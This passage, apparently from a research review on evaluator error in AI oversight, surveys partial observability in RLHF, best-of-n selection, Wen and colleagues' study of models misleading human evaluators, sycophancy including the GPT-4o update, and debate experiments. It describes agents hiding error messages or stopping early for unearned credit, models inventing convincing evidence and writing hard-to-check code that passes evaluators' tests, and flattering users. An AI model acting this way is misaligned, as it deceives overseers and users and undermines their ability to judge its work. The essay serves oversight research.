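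Python alone scores 0 points, installing NumPy scores 5, and a failed attempt scores −1. A detailed log after a success subtracts 1 point because it is a nuisance. The installation again works half the time. The table compares a suspicious evaluator, who thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log means NumPy is installed, with a trusting one, who thinks the chance is 90%.

| What the agent does after installing Python | True average | As it looks to the suspicious evaluator | As it looks to the trusting evaluator |
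|---|---|---|---|
| Tries NumPy with default logging | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Tries NumPy with detailed logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Stops | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Feedback from the suspicious evaluator trains the agent to use detailed logging, which loses half a point per run. When the evaluator is trusting, the agent learns to do nothing and get credit for work the evaluator assumes it did.

No intermediate level of trust would fix this. An agent that stops produces the silent log every time. An agent that tries NumPy with default logging produces it only when the installation succeeds. Otherwise it produces an error message, which looks worse. Stopping therefore always looks better than the best policy, even though it is worth 2 points less.

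An evaluator's suspicion can also lead an agent to attempt something it shouldn't. Suppose that in the CUDA example the installation works only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the driver. An evaluator who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure will value stopping at −4.4 points. The same evaluator will correctly value an open attempt at −2.5 points on average, so training favours the attempt. The agent then usually fails, but the visible failure shows that it isn't hiding anything.

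Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who meets with an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. Spending the whole hour on last week's work would leave the advisor better informed but make worse use of the meeting.

### Why training leads to at least one of these failures

Lang and colleagues name the two failures and define them by comparison with the best policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error than the best policy and looks better to the evaluator. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the best policy but is worth less. Neither definition requires intent, so the robot hand would count as deceptive if its position raised the evaluators' estimates in this way.

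Their main theorem is about the policy that looks best to the evaluator, which standard RLHF favours. If that policy isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy looks worse to the evaluator, then the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof rests on a simple identity. For any policy,

average observed return − average true return = average E⁺ − average E⁻

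because every gap between appearance and reality is either an overestimate or an underestimate. The favoured policy looks better than the best policy but is worth less, so its gap must be larger. The gap can only grow if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. A rise in overestimation is deceptive inflation, since the policy also looks better, and a fall in underestimation is overjustification, since the policy is also worth less.

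In the CUDA example, the gap is 0 when the agent shows its errors and 1.5 when it hides them, and the whole increase is overestimation. In the NumPy example with the trusting evaluator, both failures occur together. When the agent stops instead of trying NumPy under default logging, the average overestimation error rises from 0 to 4.5 points and the average underestimation error falls from 0.25 to 0.

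The theorem assumes that a given run always produces the same observation. The step from feedback to policy also assumes unlimited comparisons, an evaluator who chooses according to the formula above, and a learning system that treats the choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. Real people do not calculate expected returns over every possible sequence of events. Lang and colleagues call their assumption optimistic because they expect the problems with real evaluators to be at least as bad, which is plausible but not part of the proof.

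The theorem also does not establish how often the favoured policy differs from the best one. Even a large overestimation error is not enough to show that an evaluator will prefer the wrong work. In another of the paper's examples, the evaluator overrates an action that is still the best available, so training on their feedback does no harm.

The theorem's larger limitation for predicting evaluator error is that it combines partial observability with adversarial pressure. The log omits part of what happened, and training then selects behavior that benefits from the omission. Without that selection, an evaluator with a partial view would still make mistakes, but nothing would push the mistakes towards approving bad work. The theorem is good evidence that the combination is dangerous, but it does not show how much partial observability matters when the agent was not trained on feedback from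 evaluators with a partial view.

### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

Developers might avoid these failures if they knew what evaluators believed when they saw each log. They could then treat the feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator thought had happened, and infer from it what the evaluator values.

This works in the NumPy example. A suspicious evaluator values the silent log at 0.5 points, and the developer knows that the evaluator believes there is a 10% chance that NumPy is installed. From other runs, whose logs have only one explanation, the developer learns that the evaluator values stopping after Python at 0. All 0.5 points must therefore come from the 10% chance of success, so a successful installation is worth 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5 points. The developer can now train the agent to install NumPy quietly, even though the evaluator never recognised a quiet success.

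The same method fails in the CUDA example. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely. Their feedback then shows only that a success is worth 10 points on average. A reward of 10 for either kind of success fits that average, but so does a reward of 110 for a success with suppression and −90 for one without. An agent trained on the second set of rewards would suppress errors, and more feedback on the same logs would not rule those rewards out.

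Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty the ambiguity. In general, a change to the returns is undetectable if its average is zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible observation. Ambiguity remains if some nonzero change of this kind is also consistent with how the rewards of individual states add up. Otherwise, the feedback determines every return up to a constant, which does not affect which policy is best. In that case, small errors in the developer's estimate of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

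The researchers tested both approaches on the two examples with a simulated evaluator. They computed the evaluator's choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of distinct runs, fitted a reward model to them, and found the policy that scored highest under that model. Standard RLHF produced a suboptimal policy in all four settings. A version that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three. In the fourth, a CUDA setting with the values used above, its policy still hid errors because of the ambiguity. The other CUDA setting was also ambiguous in theory, and the researchers attribute the success there to luck.

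They then varied the evaluator's beliefs and the penalties to see when standard RLHF would switch from one policy to another. The CUDA results matched the predicted thresholds exactly, and the NumPy results matched in all but four cases. These experiments confirm that the mathematics describes the simulation correctly, but they provide no evidence about people.

Developers could also show evaluators the full record of some runs. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing complete views, which take more resources, with partial ones, which take fewer. The CUDA numbers allow a rough estimate of how many complete views would be needed. Suppose the developer audits a random share of runs and averages the ratings. A hidden failure is rated −2 without an audit and −5 with one, so the developer would have to audit more than two-thirds of runs before hiding a failure was rated worse on average than reporting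 it. Deducting 17 extra points for each hidden failure that an audit uncovers would reduce the required share to just over 10%.

### Visible facts that the evaluator does not recognise

People can't realistically hold a belief about every state a computer passed through. A follow-up paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), assumes instead that they think in terms of features, such as whether code is valid, simple or insecure. A run's value is the sum of its features' strengths, each multiplied by how much the person likes that feature. The person's feedback follows the same formula, but uses the features they believe are there.

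This version also covers evaluators who have access to everything. Lang and Forré distinguish people who cannot see the whole run from people who see it but lack the competence to judge it, such as someone who reads a complete proof and cannot tell whether it is correct. Most participants in the timetable task were in the second group.

In one of their examples, an evaluator reads four blocks of code and overlooks a security vulnerability in one of them. As far as the evaluator knows, none of the four has a vulnerability, so the feedback doesn't show how they feel about vulnerabilities. A reward function that favours insecure code fits the feedback as well as one that penalises it.

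Adding one block in which the evaluator notices a vulnerability solves the problem. Suppose the evaluator gives 1 point to the valid block whose vulnerability they missed, and −2 to another valid block where they spot one. A developer who knows what the evaluator noticed can infer that validity is worth 1 point and a vulnerability −3, so the corrected score for the first block is −2. Evaluators therefore don't need to catch every vulnerability, as long as they sometimes catch one and the developer knows when they did.

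That second condition is hard to meet. A developer who already knew about the overlooked vulnerability could point it out. Lang and Forré suggest using AI models to supply the missing knowledge. A capable model's internal representations would stand in for what the code contains. To approximate what the person noticed, developers could instruct the same model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, weaker version of it. Lang and Forré's work is theoretical, and they describe matching the evaluator's beliefs as the most speculative part of the proposal.

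### When a helpful assistant shows less

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can withhold information from an evaluator without working against them, though the CUDA example might suggest otherwise. The assistant in the paper has the same goals as the person it helps, but only the person knows exactly what those goals are. The assistant interferes with the person's observations if it takes an action that gives them less information than another action with the same effects would have.

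Such an assistant often has good reason to reveal errors. In one example, it installs CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 point if CUDA works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment would lose half a point on average, so the person doesn't run it. If the assistant turns logging on first, the person runs the experiment only when CUDA works, and the average result over all installations is a gain of half a point. RLHF trained the agent in the earlier example to hide the same kind of error message.

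In other cases the best assistant hides information. Suppose a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which of them are compatible with the other software on the machine. If it has no way to explain this, it can remove the incompatible versions from the list so that the person will choose one that works. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant no longer has this reason to hide information if it can communicate freely with the person. They add that real communication takes time and that people and assistants may misunderstand each other.

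An assistant may also have reason to simplify information for someone who makes mistakes. In another example, a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth nothing, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7 points. A long manual explains which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary only identifies the better one.

If the person chooses by the same formula as before, with β = 1, they pick the wrong setting 1.8% of the time after the summary and 13.5% of the time after the manual. The average payoff barely changes (3.93 points against 3.86), because nearly all the extra mistakes occur when the choice matters little. An evaluator's error rate can therefore rise a lot without causing much more harm.

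The example is weaker evidence that long documents confuse people. Emmons and colleagues describe the manual as more complicated and easier to misread, but their formula does not include length. The simulated person makes more mistakes after reading the manual because it sometimes shows that the two settings are almost equally good, and in the formula people choose less consistently when the difference is small.

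Emmons and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a person chose among five products. The person saw one attribute of each product. The assistant saw a second attribute of some products and could hide products from the person. When the assistant saw none of these second attributes, hiding products only lowered the average payoff. The more of them it saw, the more products it was worth hiding. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, in effect making the choice itself. The researchers leave tests with human subjects to future work.

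These results suggest that evaluators with less information don't always make more errors. A shorter view can improve a decision if someone with the right knowledge and goals chose what to leave out. An evaluator usually can't tell from the shortened view whether that person had the right knowledge or goals.

### Records that are too long to read

Casper and colleagues note that people with full access may still run short of time, attention or care, and call the result effective partial observability. Agents have made this much more common. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe an evaluation in which an AI agent had to produce a machine learning paper from a research brief. The agent started 79 sub-agents, which generated 89% of the run's almost 13 million tokens. At about three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need roughly 650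 hours to read them all.

The finished paper would not have shown a reviewer how the agents spent their effort. Pilditch and colleagues used AI models to label the phases of the work, and found mostly operational tasks and manuscript writing, with little sign of sustained hypothesis development. Their software links each label to the part of the transcript it describes, so a reviewer can check it. The labels can still be wrong, and the researchers point out that agreement between models does not show that a label is correct.

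Missing information and unread information need different remedies. If a log never recorded an error, an evaluator will not find it by spending more time on the log, so someone has to change what the system records. If the error is on page 900 of a transcript, the evaluator could find it with enough time, a good search or a pointer to the right page. Adding more material helps when information is missing, but may make unread information harder to find.

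An evaluator who reads only an AI-written summary of a long transcript has an incomplete view, like the evaluator with the CUDA log, because they can't see what the summary omits. If developers train the summarising model on evaluators' approval, omissions that make the work look better could become more common. Links from the summary to the transcript help only if evaluators follow them.

The theorem also applies less well to unread information, because its proof assumes that the same run always produces the same observation. An evaluator who samples pages at random may see an error in one reading and miss it in the next. The identity linking the two kinds of error still holds, but it no longer follows directly that standard RLHF will favour the policy with the highest observed return.

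### Evidence from human evaluators

The mathematical case that partial observability causes evaluator error is much stronger than the evidence from human evaluators. Lang et al. and Emmons et al. tested simulated evaluators that followed the formulas in their models. Lang and Forré cite other researchers' experiments with artificial evaluators, including one in which a language model appeared to have completed a checklist because it had altered a file without the evaluator's knowledge.

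The robot hand fooled real people, and it seems clear that this happened because the video did not show depth. But Casper and colleagues do not report error rates or compare these people with evaluators who had a second camera angle. They also cite a study in which people checking AI-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time, so full access and plenty of time are evidently not enough when the work is hard to judge.

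The code review studies offer only indirect evidence about partial observability. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did much better on visible failures than on silent defects, as we would expect from the CUDA example, but the two categories involved different bugs, and participants always had access to the code. Zietsman did withhold information, but from an AI evaluator rather than a human one.

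Real people had restricted access to the text in debate experiments, where judges could not see the passage under discussion, and in a disputed RLHF experiment that used truncated texts. Both settings also involved adversarial pressure, so the errors are harder to attribute to the missing text alone.

A cleaner test would use finished runs from an agent that had not been trained on the evaluators' feedback. One group of evaluators would get a short log without the decisive fact, a second would get the same log with the fact added, and a third would get hundreds of pages that included the fact. The difference between the first two groups would measure the effect of missing information. If the third group did worse than the second, the volume of material would be the cause, and giving the third group more time would show how much of the loss was due to reading speed.

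## Adversarial pressure: outputs optimised for approval

Work can look better than it is even when the evaluator can see all of it. Suppose a company asks a model for 16 drafts of a report and keeps the one its reviewer rates highest. The reviewer is more likely to have overrated that draft than the others, even though nobody tried to fool the reviewer. If the developer then trains the model on the reviewer's ratings, later drafts will contain more of whatever raised those ratings, whether or not it made the drafts better. This differs from deliberate deception, in which a model or person knows that a draft is wrong and presents it as right.

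All of this counts as adversarial pressure, whether or not anyone means to mislead, but the strength of the evidence varies. The effect of picking the best-rated draft follows from arithmetic, and experiments can measure the effect of training on ratings. Deliberate deception is harder to establish because it depends on what the model knew. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) argues that many studies of human-like misbehaviour in models are not yet a sound basis for critical safety decisions.

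### Picking the best of 16

Suppose an output's apparent quality is its true quality plus the evaluator's error. True quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their variances add, so apparent quality has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The best-rated output therefore looks 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5 points, better than an average one. True quality and error contribute equally to the spread in ratings, so they also contribute equally to this gain, and the output is really only 1.25 points better. In general,

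true gain = apparent gain × variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of error)

Picking the best-rated output is still worthwhile, since 1.25 points is a large improvement, but it makes the evaluator's approval much less informative. Suppose an output counts as right if its true quality is at least 1 point above average, and the evaluator approves anything that looks at least that good.

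| | Random output | Best-rated of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that are right | 16% | 62% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 97% |
| Share of verdicts that are mistaken | 18% | 37% |

Selecting the best-rated of 16 outputs greatly improves the outputs but makes the evaluator's verdicts much worse. The selected output almost always looks good enough to approve, so the evaluator nearly always approves it when it is wrong.

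A second evaluator whose errors were independent of the first one's would approve only about 30% of those wrong outputs. This is still more than 16%, because the wrong outputs that remain after selection tend to be nearly correct.

Averaging many independent ratings before choosing would also help, but evaluators often make the same mistakes. If half of the error variance were common to all of them, error would still account for a third of the apparent gain, however many people rated each output. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions may bias all the people who rate outputs for training in the same direction, and that checking whether they agree would not reveal this.

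### Searching for what the checker misses

Picking outputs by approval does no harm if the check is error-free. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives Sudoku as an example of a puzzle that is slow to solve but trivial to check. Anyone can test a completed grid against every rule, so even a search through a million wrong grids would not find one that passes.

John Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives an example where checking is harder than producing. It's easy to write a program that halts (eventually stops running), such as one that prints a word and ends. But no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it halts.

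One commenter on Wentworth's post doubted that this matters in practice, because an evaluator can insist on clear cases. Someone who asks for a pile of sand over six inches tall and gets one barely over can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, an evaluator who wants a program that halts can reject any program they can't understand. This rule reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

A reply in the same thread argued that sending back unclear work isn't enough when someone is searching for cases that fool the checker. The search could find a program that seems to halt but doesn't, and the evaluator would see no reason to send it back. On this view, checking is hard in the halting example because the checker must be right about every input, including the ones an adversary would choose.

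The first commenter agreed that an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to look everywhere, but argued that AI systems could point out flaws, which people can usually then confirm. Another commenter objected that confirming that no flaws remain is much harder. An AI critic can therefore reduce false positives, but when it finds no flaws, that is only reassuring if it finds most of the flaws that exist.

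### Human evaluators before and after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on human approval makes people worse at evaluating its work. People judged outputs from a model before and after RLHF, without being told which version had produced each one.

In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or around 15 minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. The ground truth came from three to five people who had no time limit.

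In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. A fully confident verdict earned them $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, with less confident verdicts earning amounts in between. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, which numbered 34 on average.

Having people rate every output during training would be too expensive, so developers usually train a reward model to predict their ratings. For question answering, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they rewarded the model for programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied mostly on a few simple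 tests of their own.

| Task and training reward | False positive rate before and after RLHF | Mistaken verdicts before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, reward from similar verdicts | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Question answering, reward from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After the model was trained, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its outputs, though the share of correct outputs barely changed. The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the increase. A few gullible evaluators can't explain it either, because 71% to 90% of evaluators in each setting made more mistakes with the trained model. On the programming task, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's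 programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

A greater readiness to approve probably doesn't explain all of the extra mistakes. In the first row of the table, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time. If about half of the answers were right, as in the Chatbot Arena setting, a person who approved everything would have been wrong only about half the time, so the evaluators must have been more likely to approve wrong answers than right ones.

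The trained model's arguments contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. Its programs were harder to read and often passed the evaluators' own tests. In one case, the original model put part of its program in a separate function, where people could easily spot the error. The trained model wrote tangled nested loops that passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3%.

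Wen and colleagues also trained models with the ground truth as the reward. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the approval-based rewards. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough to produce the full effect.

These results don't show that the model knew its answers were wrong. The researchers tried using a probe to detect signs of deception in the model's internal activity. Such probes had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but this one did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model. The model may have been unable to tell whether its programs worked, in which case it had no hidden knowledge for the probe to detect.

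### Training on stories the models had not read

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute that the original experiment shows how strong that incentive is under standard RLHF. They found in the code that the reward models for the question-answering task received the question, the answers and the argument, but never the story. The models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

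The model in training saw only the beginning of each story, because the code cut the text to about a tenth of its average length. An AI model compared the cut and full versions and judged that, in 86–88% of cases, the cut version lacked the information needed to answer. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. It had little chance of earning a higher reward by finding the right answer, so it could only improve its arguments.

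They then reran the Chatbot Arena setting with a newer model, gave both the model and the reward model the full stories, rewrote the reward model's instructions, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. The reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls, disappeared.

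This rerun changed several things, so Chandna and colleagues also tried the newer set-up with the old restrictions on the stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return. This result fits poorly with their summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. Full stories helped the model learn to answer correctly, but the newer model or the new instructions may have been enough to stop accuracy from falling.

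Chandna and colleagues' definition of reward hacking also excludes models whose reward rises while their accuracy stays flat, yet the original evaluators were misled by models whose accuracy had barely changed. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often people would approve wrong answers from the retrained model.

The original post of the critique includes a reply from Wen's team, who say that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate and meant to imitate flawed human supervision, since people with little time can't check every claim against a long article either. The team did not instruct the model to deceive, show it examples of deception or explicitly reward deception, and they argue that using a reward with exploitable weaknesses is not the same as intending to produce misconduct. They also say that common training software often truncates text,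 and that many companies can't afford to train on long documents as the leading labs can. They concede that intentionality is a spectrum and that people can reasonably disagree about where this experiment falls.

Studying a reward model with limited information is reasonable, but the paper should have disclosed the limits. The comparison with hurried people is also imperfect, because a person with three minutes can look up a quotation in the passage, while these reward models had no passage to search. Chandna and colleagues point out that judges in an earlier experiment who couldn't read the full text had other help, including a tool that verified quotations.

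### Optimisation, missing information or both

The critique concerns how the models were trained, not how the evaluators' verdicts were measured, and evaluators did approve more wrong answers after training. They had the same access to the passages and the same three minutes for both versions of the model, so these limits alone can't explain the increase. Training on an approval-based reward must have changed the outputs in a way that misled them.

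That training probably taught mainly persuasion because neither the model nor the reward model had the story. With it, the reward model could have penalised invented evidence, and the model could have earned more reward by being right. The formal model of hidden information similarly predicts that training favours whatever looks good to an evaluator with an incomplete view.

The models trained on the ground truth probably read the same shortened stories. If so, the shortened text alone was not enough to make a model so misleading, and the reward also had to favour convincing answers over correct ones.

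To separate the causes, researchers would need to train four versions of one model, one for each combination of full or shortened stories and a reward for approval or correctness. Human evaluators would then judge all four. The version trained for approval with full stories would matter most for ordinary RLHF. It might be more accurate but also more convincing when wrong, which a simulation that measures only accuracy would not detect.

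The programming result depends less on the missing text. Chandna and colleagues found that the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. They did not rerun this task, but they say in the original post that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. The reward also matched the evaluators' judgement fairly well, since passing the two easy tests correlated with their verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as their verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). But there were only ten evaluators, and the increase in their mistakes was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

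### Flattery and user feedback

Training on approval may also increase sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically when this happens. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(b × reward), then rescales the results to sum to 1. The number b measures how strongly training favours high rewards.

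Suppose a user states a false belief and the model agrees with probability p. If every agreeing answer earns d more reward than every correction, then

probability of agreeing after training = p × e^(b × d) / (p × e^(b × d) + 1 − p)

With b × d = 2, training raises an agreement rate of 50% to 88%, and a rate of 1% to about 7%. Training therefore has the largest effect where the model's agreement was already uncertain.

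The extra reward for agreement can come from the people who compare answers, but it doesn't always follow from their choosing agreement more often on average. Suppose they choose an agreeing answer over a correction 60% of the time in nine comparisons and only 1% of the time in a tenth. On average, they choose agreement 54% of the time. But a standard reward model works with log-odds, which give the tenth comparison much more weight, so a model that fits all ten comparisons will give corrections the higher average reward.

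Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. Agreeing answers earned a higher average reward than corrections on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-reward answer from a larger set made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Both shifts were in the predicted direction, but the scores came from reward models, so the experiment doesn't show how often human evaluators prefer agreeing answers to corrections.

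In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

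When OpenAI reviewed the update, it made the same kind of error as its users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on user ratings, so approval from more users was weak evidence that the training had gone well. The expert testers were closer to the independent second evaluator in the best-of-16 example. The episode can't provide an error rate, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process.

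In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied user ratings of Anthropic's Claude models, using an AI classifier to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. But they were well below average where users had acted on the model's advice or adopted its value judgments in ways that seemed not to be their own, and users expressed regret in many of those conversations. People evidently can penalise harm they have noticed, but they have no reason to give a low rating because of a false belief they have accepted.

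These ratings come from people who chose to give feedback, and each applies to a whole conversation. They don't show how the same users would have rated a more accurate reply.

The ratings also may not carry over into training. Sharma and colleagues took a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit harmful guidance of this kind. Although users apparently preferred such responses, selecting with the model neither raised nor lowered their share by much.

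The difference could be partly due to who gives the feedback. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share the misconception in the prompt. A separate rater is less likely to share it, but may still prefer the answer that seems kinder. A direct test would have the original users and independent raters judge the same answers to the same prompts, and compare how often each group approved the false ones.

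## Debate: judging opposing arguments

A model trained on an evaluator's approval learns to present its answer as favourably as it can, and the evaluator sees only that presentation. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed adding an opponent who is rewarded for exposing anything misleading. In a debate, two AI systems or people argue for opposing answers, and a judge decides which is right. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

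Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for a single answer, which may be wrong, and a judge decides whether to accept it. Both formats involve adversarial pressure, since every speaker is trying to win. If the proposal is sound, this pressure should increase evaluator error when one side argues and reduce it when two sides do. (A "judge" here is a person. A model in the same role is still an AI evaluator.)

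### A question about a hidden story

Most of the experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The researchers mainly chose science fiction stories so that judges couldn't already know the answers. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which people are trapped on an alien ship, and the question is what the ship is mainly concerned with. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters.

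Suppose both debaters can read the story but the judge can't. The debater with the wrong answer quotes the ship's machine, which worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and argues that such masters are probably bounty hunters. The opponent replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters. Quotations can't prove this, but the first debater could refute it by quoting a single mention and has every reason to do so. If no such quotation appears, the judge can reasonably believe the claim. In a consultancy, an adviser arguing for the bounty hunters could use the same quotation from the machine, and no opponent would tell the judge that the story never mentions them.

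Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, set detailed rules for such exchanges. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software marked as genuine. Consultants had twice as much space, so judges could receive the same amount of text per round in both formats. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so one round could reveal at most about 1.8% of a story. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. Their score was

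log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued.

A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. Before the length penalty, a judge who is 90% sure scores −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong, so confident mistakes lower the score sharply.

Consultancy gives separate rates for false positives, where the judge accepts a consultant's wrong answer, and false negatives, where the judge rejects a consultant's correct answer. In a debate, a judge who picks the wrong answer makes both errors at once.

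### Experiments with human judges

In the earliest of these experiments, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 online workers had 90 seconds to answer each question and could open the story. They alternated between three versions of the task: the story alone, the story with excerpts that writers had chosen to support each answer, and the story with both excerpts and opposing written arguments. The excerpts made workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

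The team suspected that the arguments hadn't helped because neither responded to the other. In the two-turn experiment, they added counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgment. With the story and excerpts, these judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time and the wrong answer 17.5% of the time. When they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. They abstained in the remaining cases. The differences between the two conditions weren't statistically significant. Because the judges had excerpts in both conditions, the experiment tested the value of arguing separately from the value of finding evidence.

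Michael and colleagues hid the whole story from the judges. Their 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). When a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge accepted it 40% of the time. If half of the consultants argued for the right answer, the 74% overall accuracy implies that judges rejected the right answer about 12% of the time.

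Consultancy did even worse under the scoring rule. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, where stopping immediately at 50% would have earned them −1. The length penalty lowered their consultancy scores by at most about 0.2 points. They were right in three-quarters of consultancies, but their confident mistakes cancelled out nearly everything they gained from being right.

The researchers also examined what caused the roughly 25 mistakes in each format. In 52% of the consultancy mistakes, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debate mistakes, the honest debater didn't use the evidence well. In a third of the debate mistakes, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, before anyone could respond.

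The comparison wasn't fully controlled. Debates began in February 2023, but consultancy began only in June, and the group of participants changed over that time.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. They limited each transcript to 900 words over three rounds and kept 21 human judges after screening. The judges' accuracy was 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. Letting judges ask questions during a debate made no difference.

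Michael and colleagues had also tried AI debaters, but found no advantage for debate over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates between GPT-4 models and 80% of consultancies. The models quoted less than half as much text per round as people did, and often repeated quotations. Khan and colleagues generated 16 candidate arguments at a time and kept the most persuasive, which may explain why their debaters were more useful.

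### Making the advocates more persuasive

Choosing the most persuasive of several arguments is the same kind of selection as choosing the best-rated of 16 outputs. In the previous section's worked example, that selection greatly increases the false positive rate. Khan and colleagues varied the amount of selection and measured the effect on AI evaluators. With more selection, consultants became more persuasive when they were wrong relative to when they were right, so the evaluators' accuracy fell. In debates, greater persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more, so accuracy rose.

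This is the most direct evidence that the effect of adversarial pressure depends on whether someone argues back, because the researchers directly changed the pressure. They suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for right answers and poorly for wrong ones, so their arguments for wrong answers have more room to improve. In a debate, an opponent who can quote the story would presumably counter some of the tricks behind this improvement.

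Results from human judges show the same pattern, but more weakly. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled human advocates raised judges' accuracy from 78% to 84% in debates and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancies, though neither change was significant. The error rates in consultancies changed more. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 13% to 40%, while the share of right answers they rejected fell from 26% to about 12%. Skilled consultants made judges more willing to agree with them, especially when the consultants were wrong.

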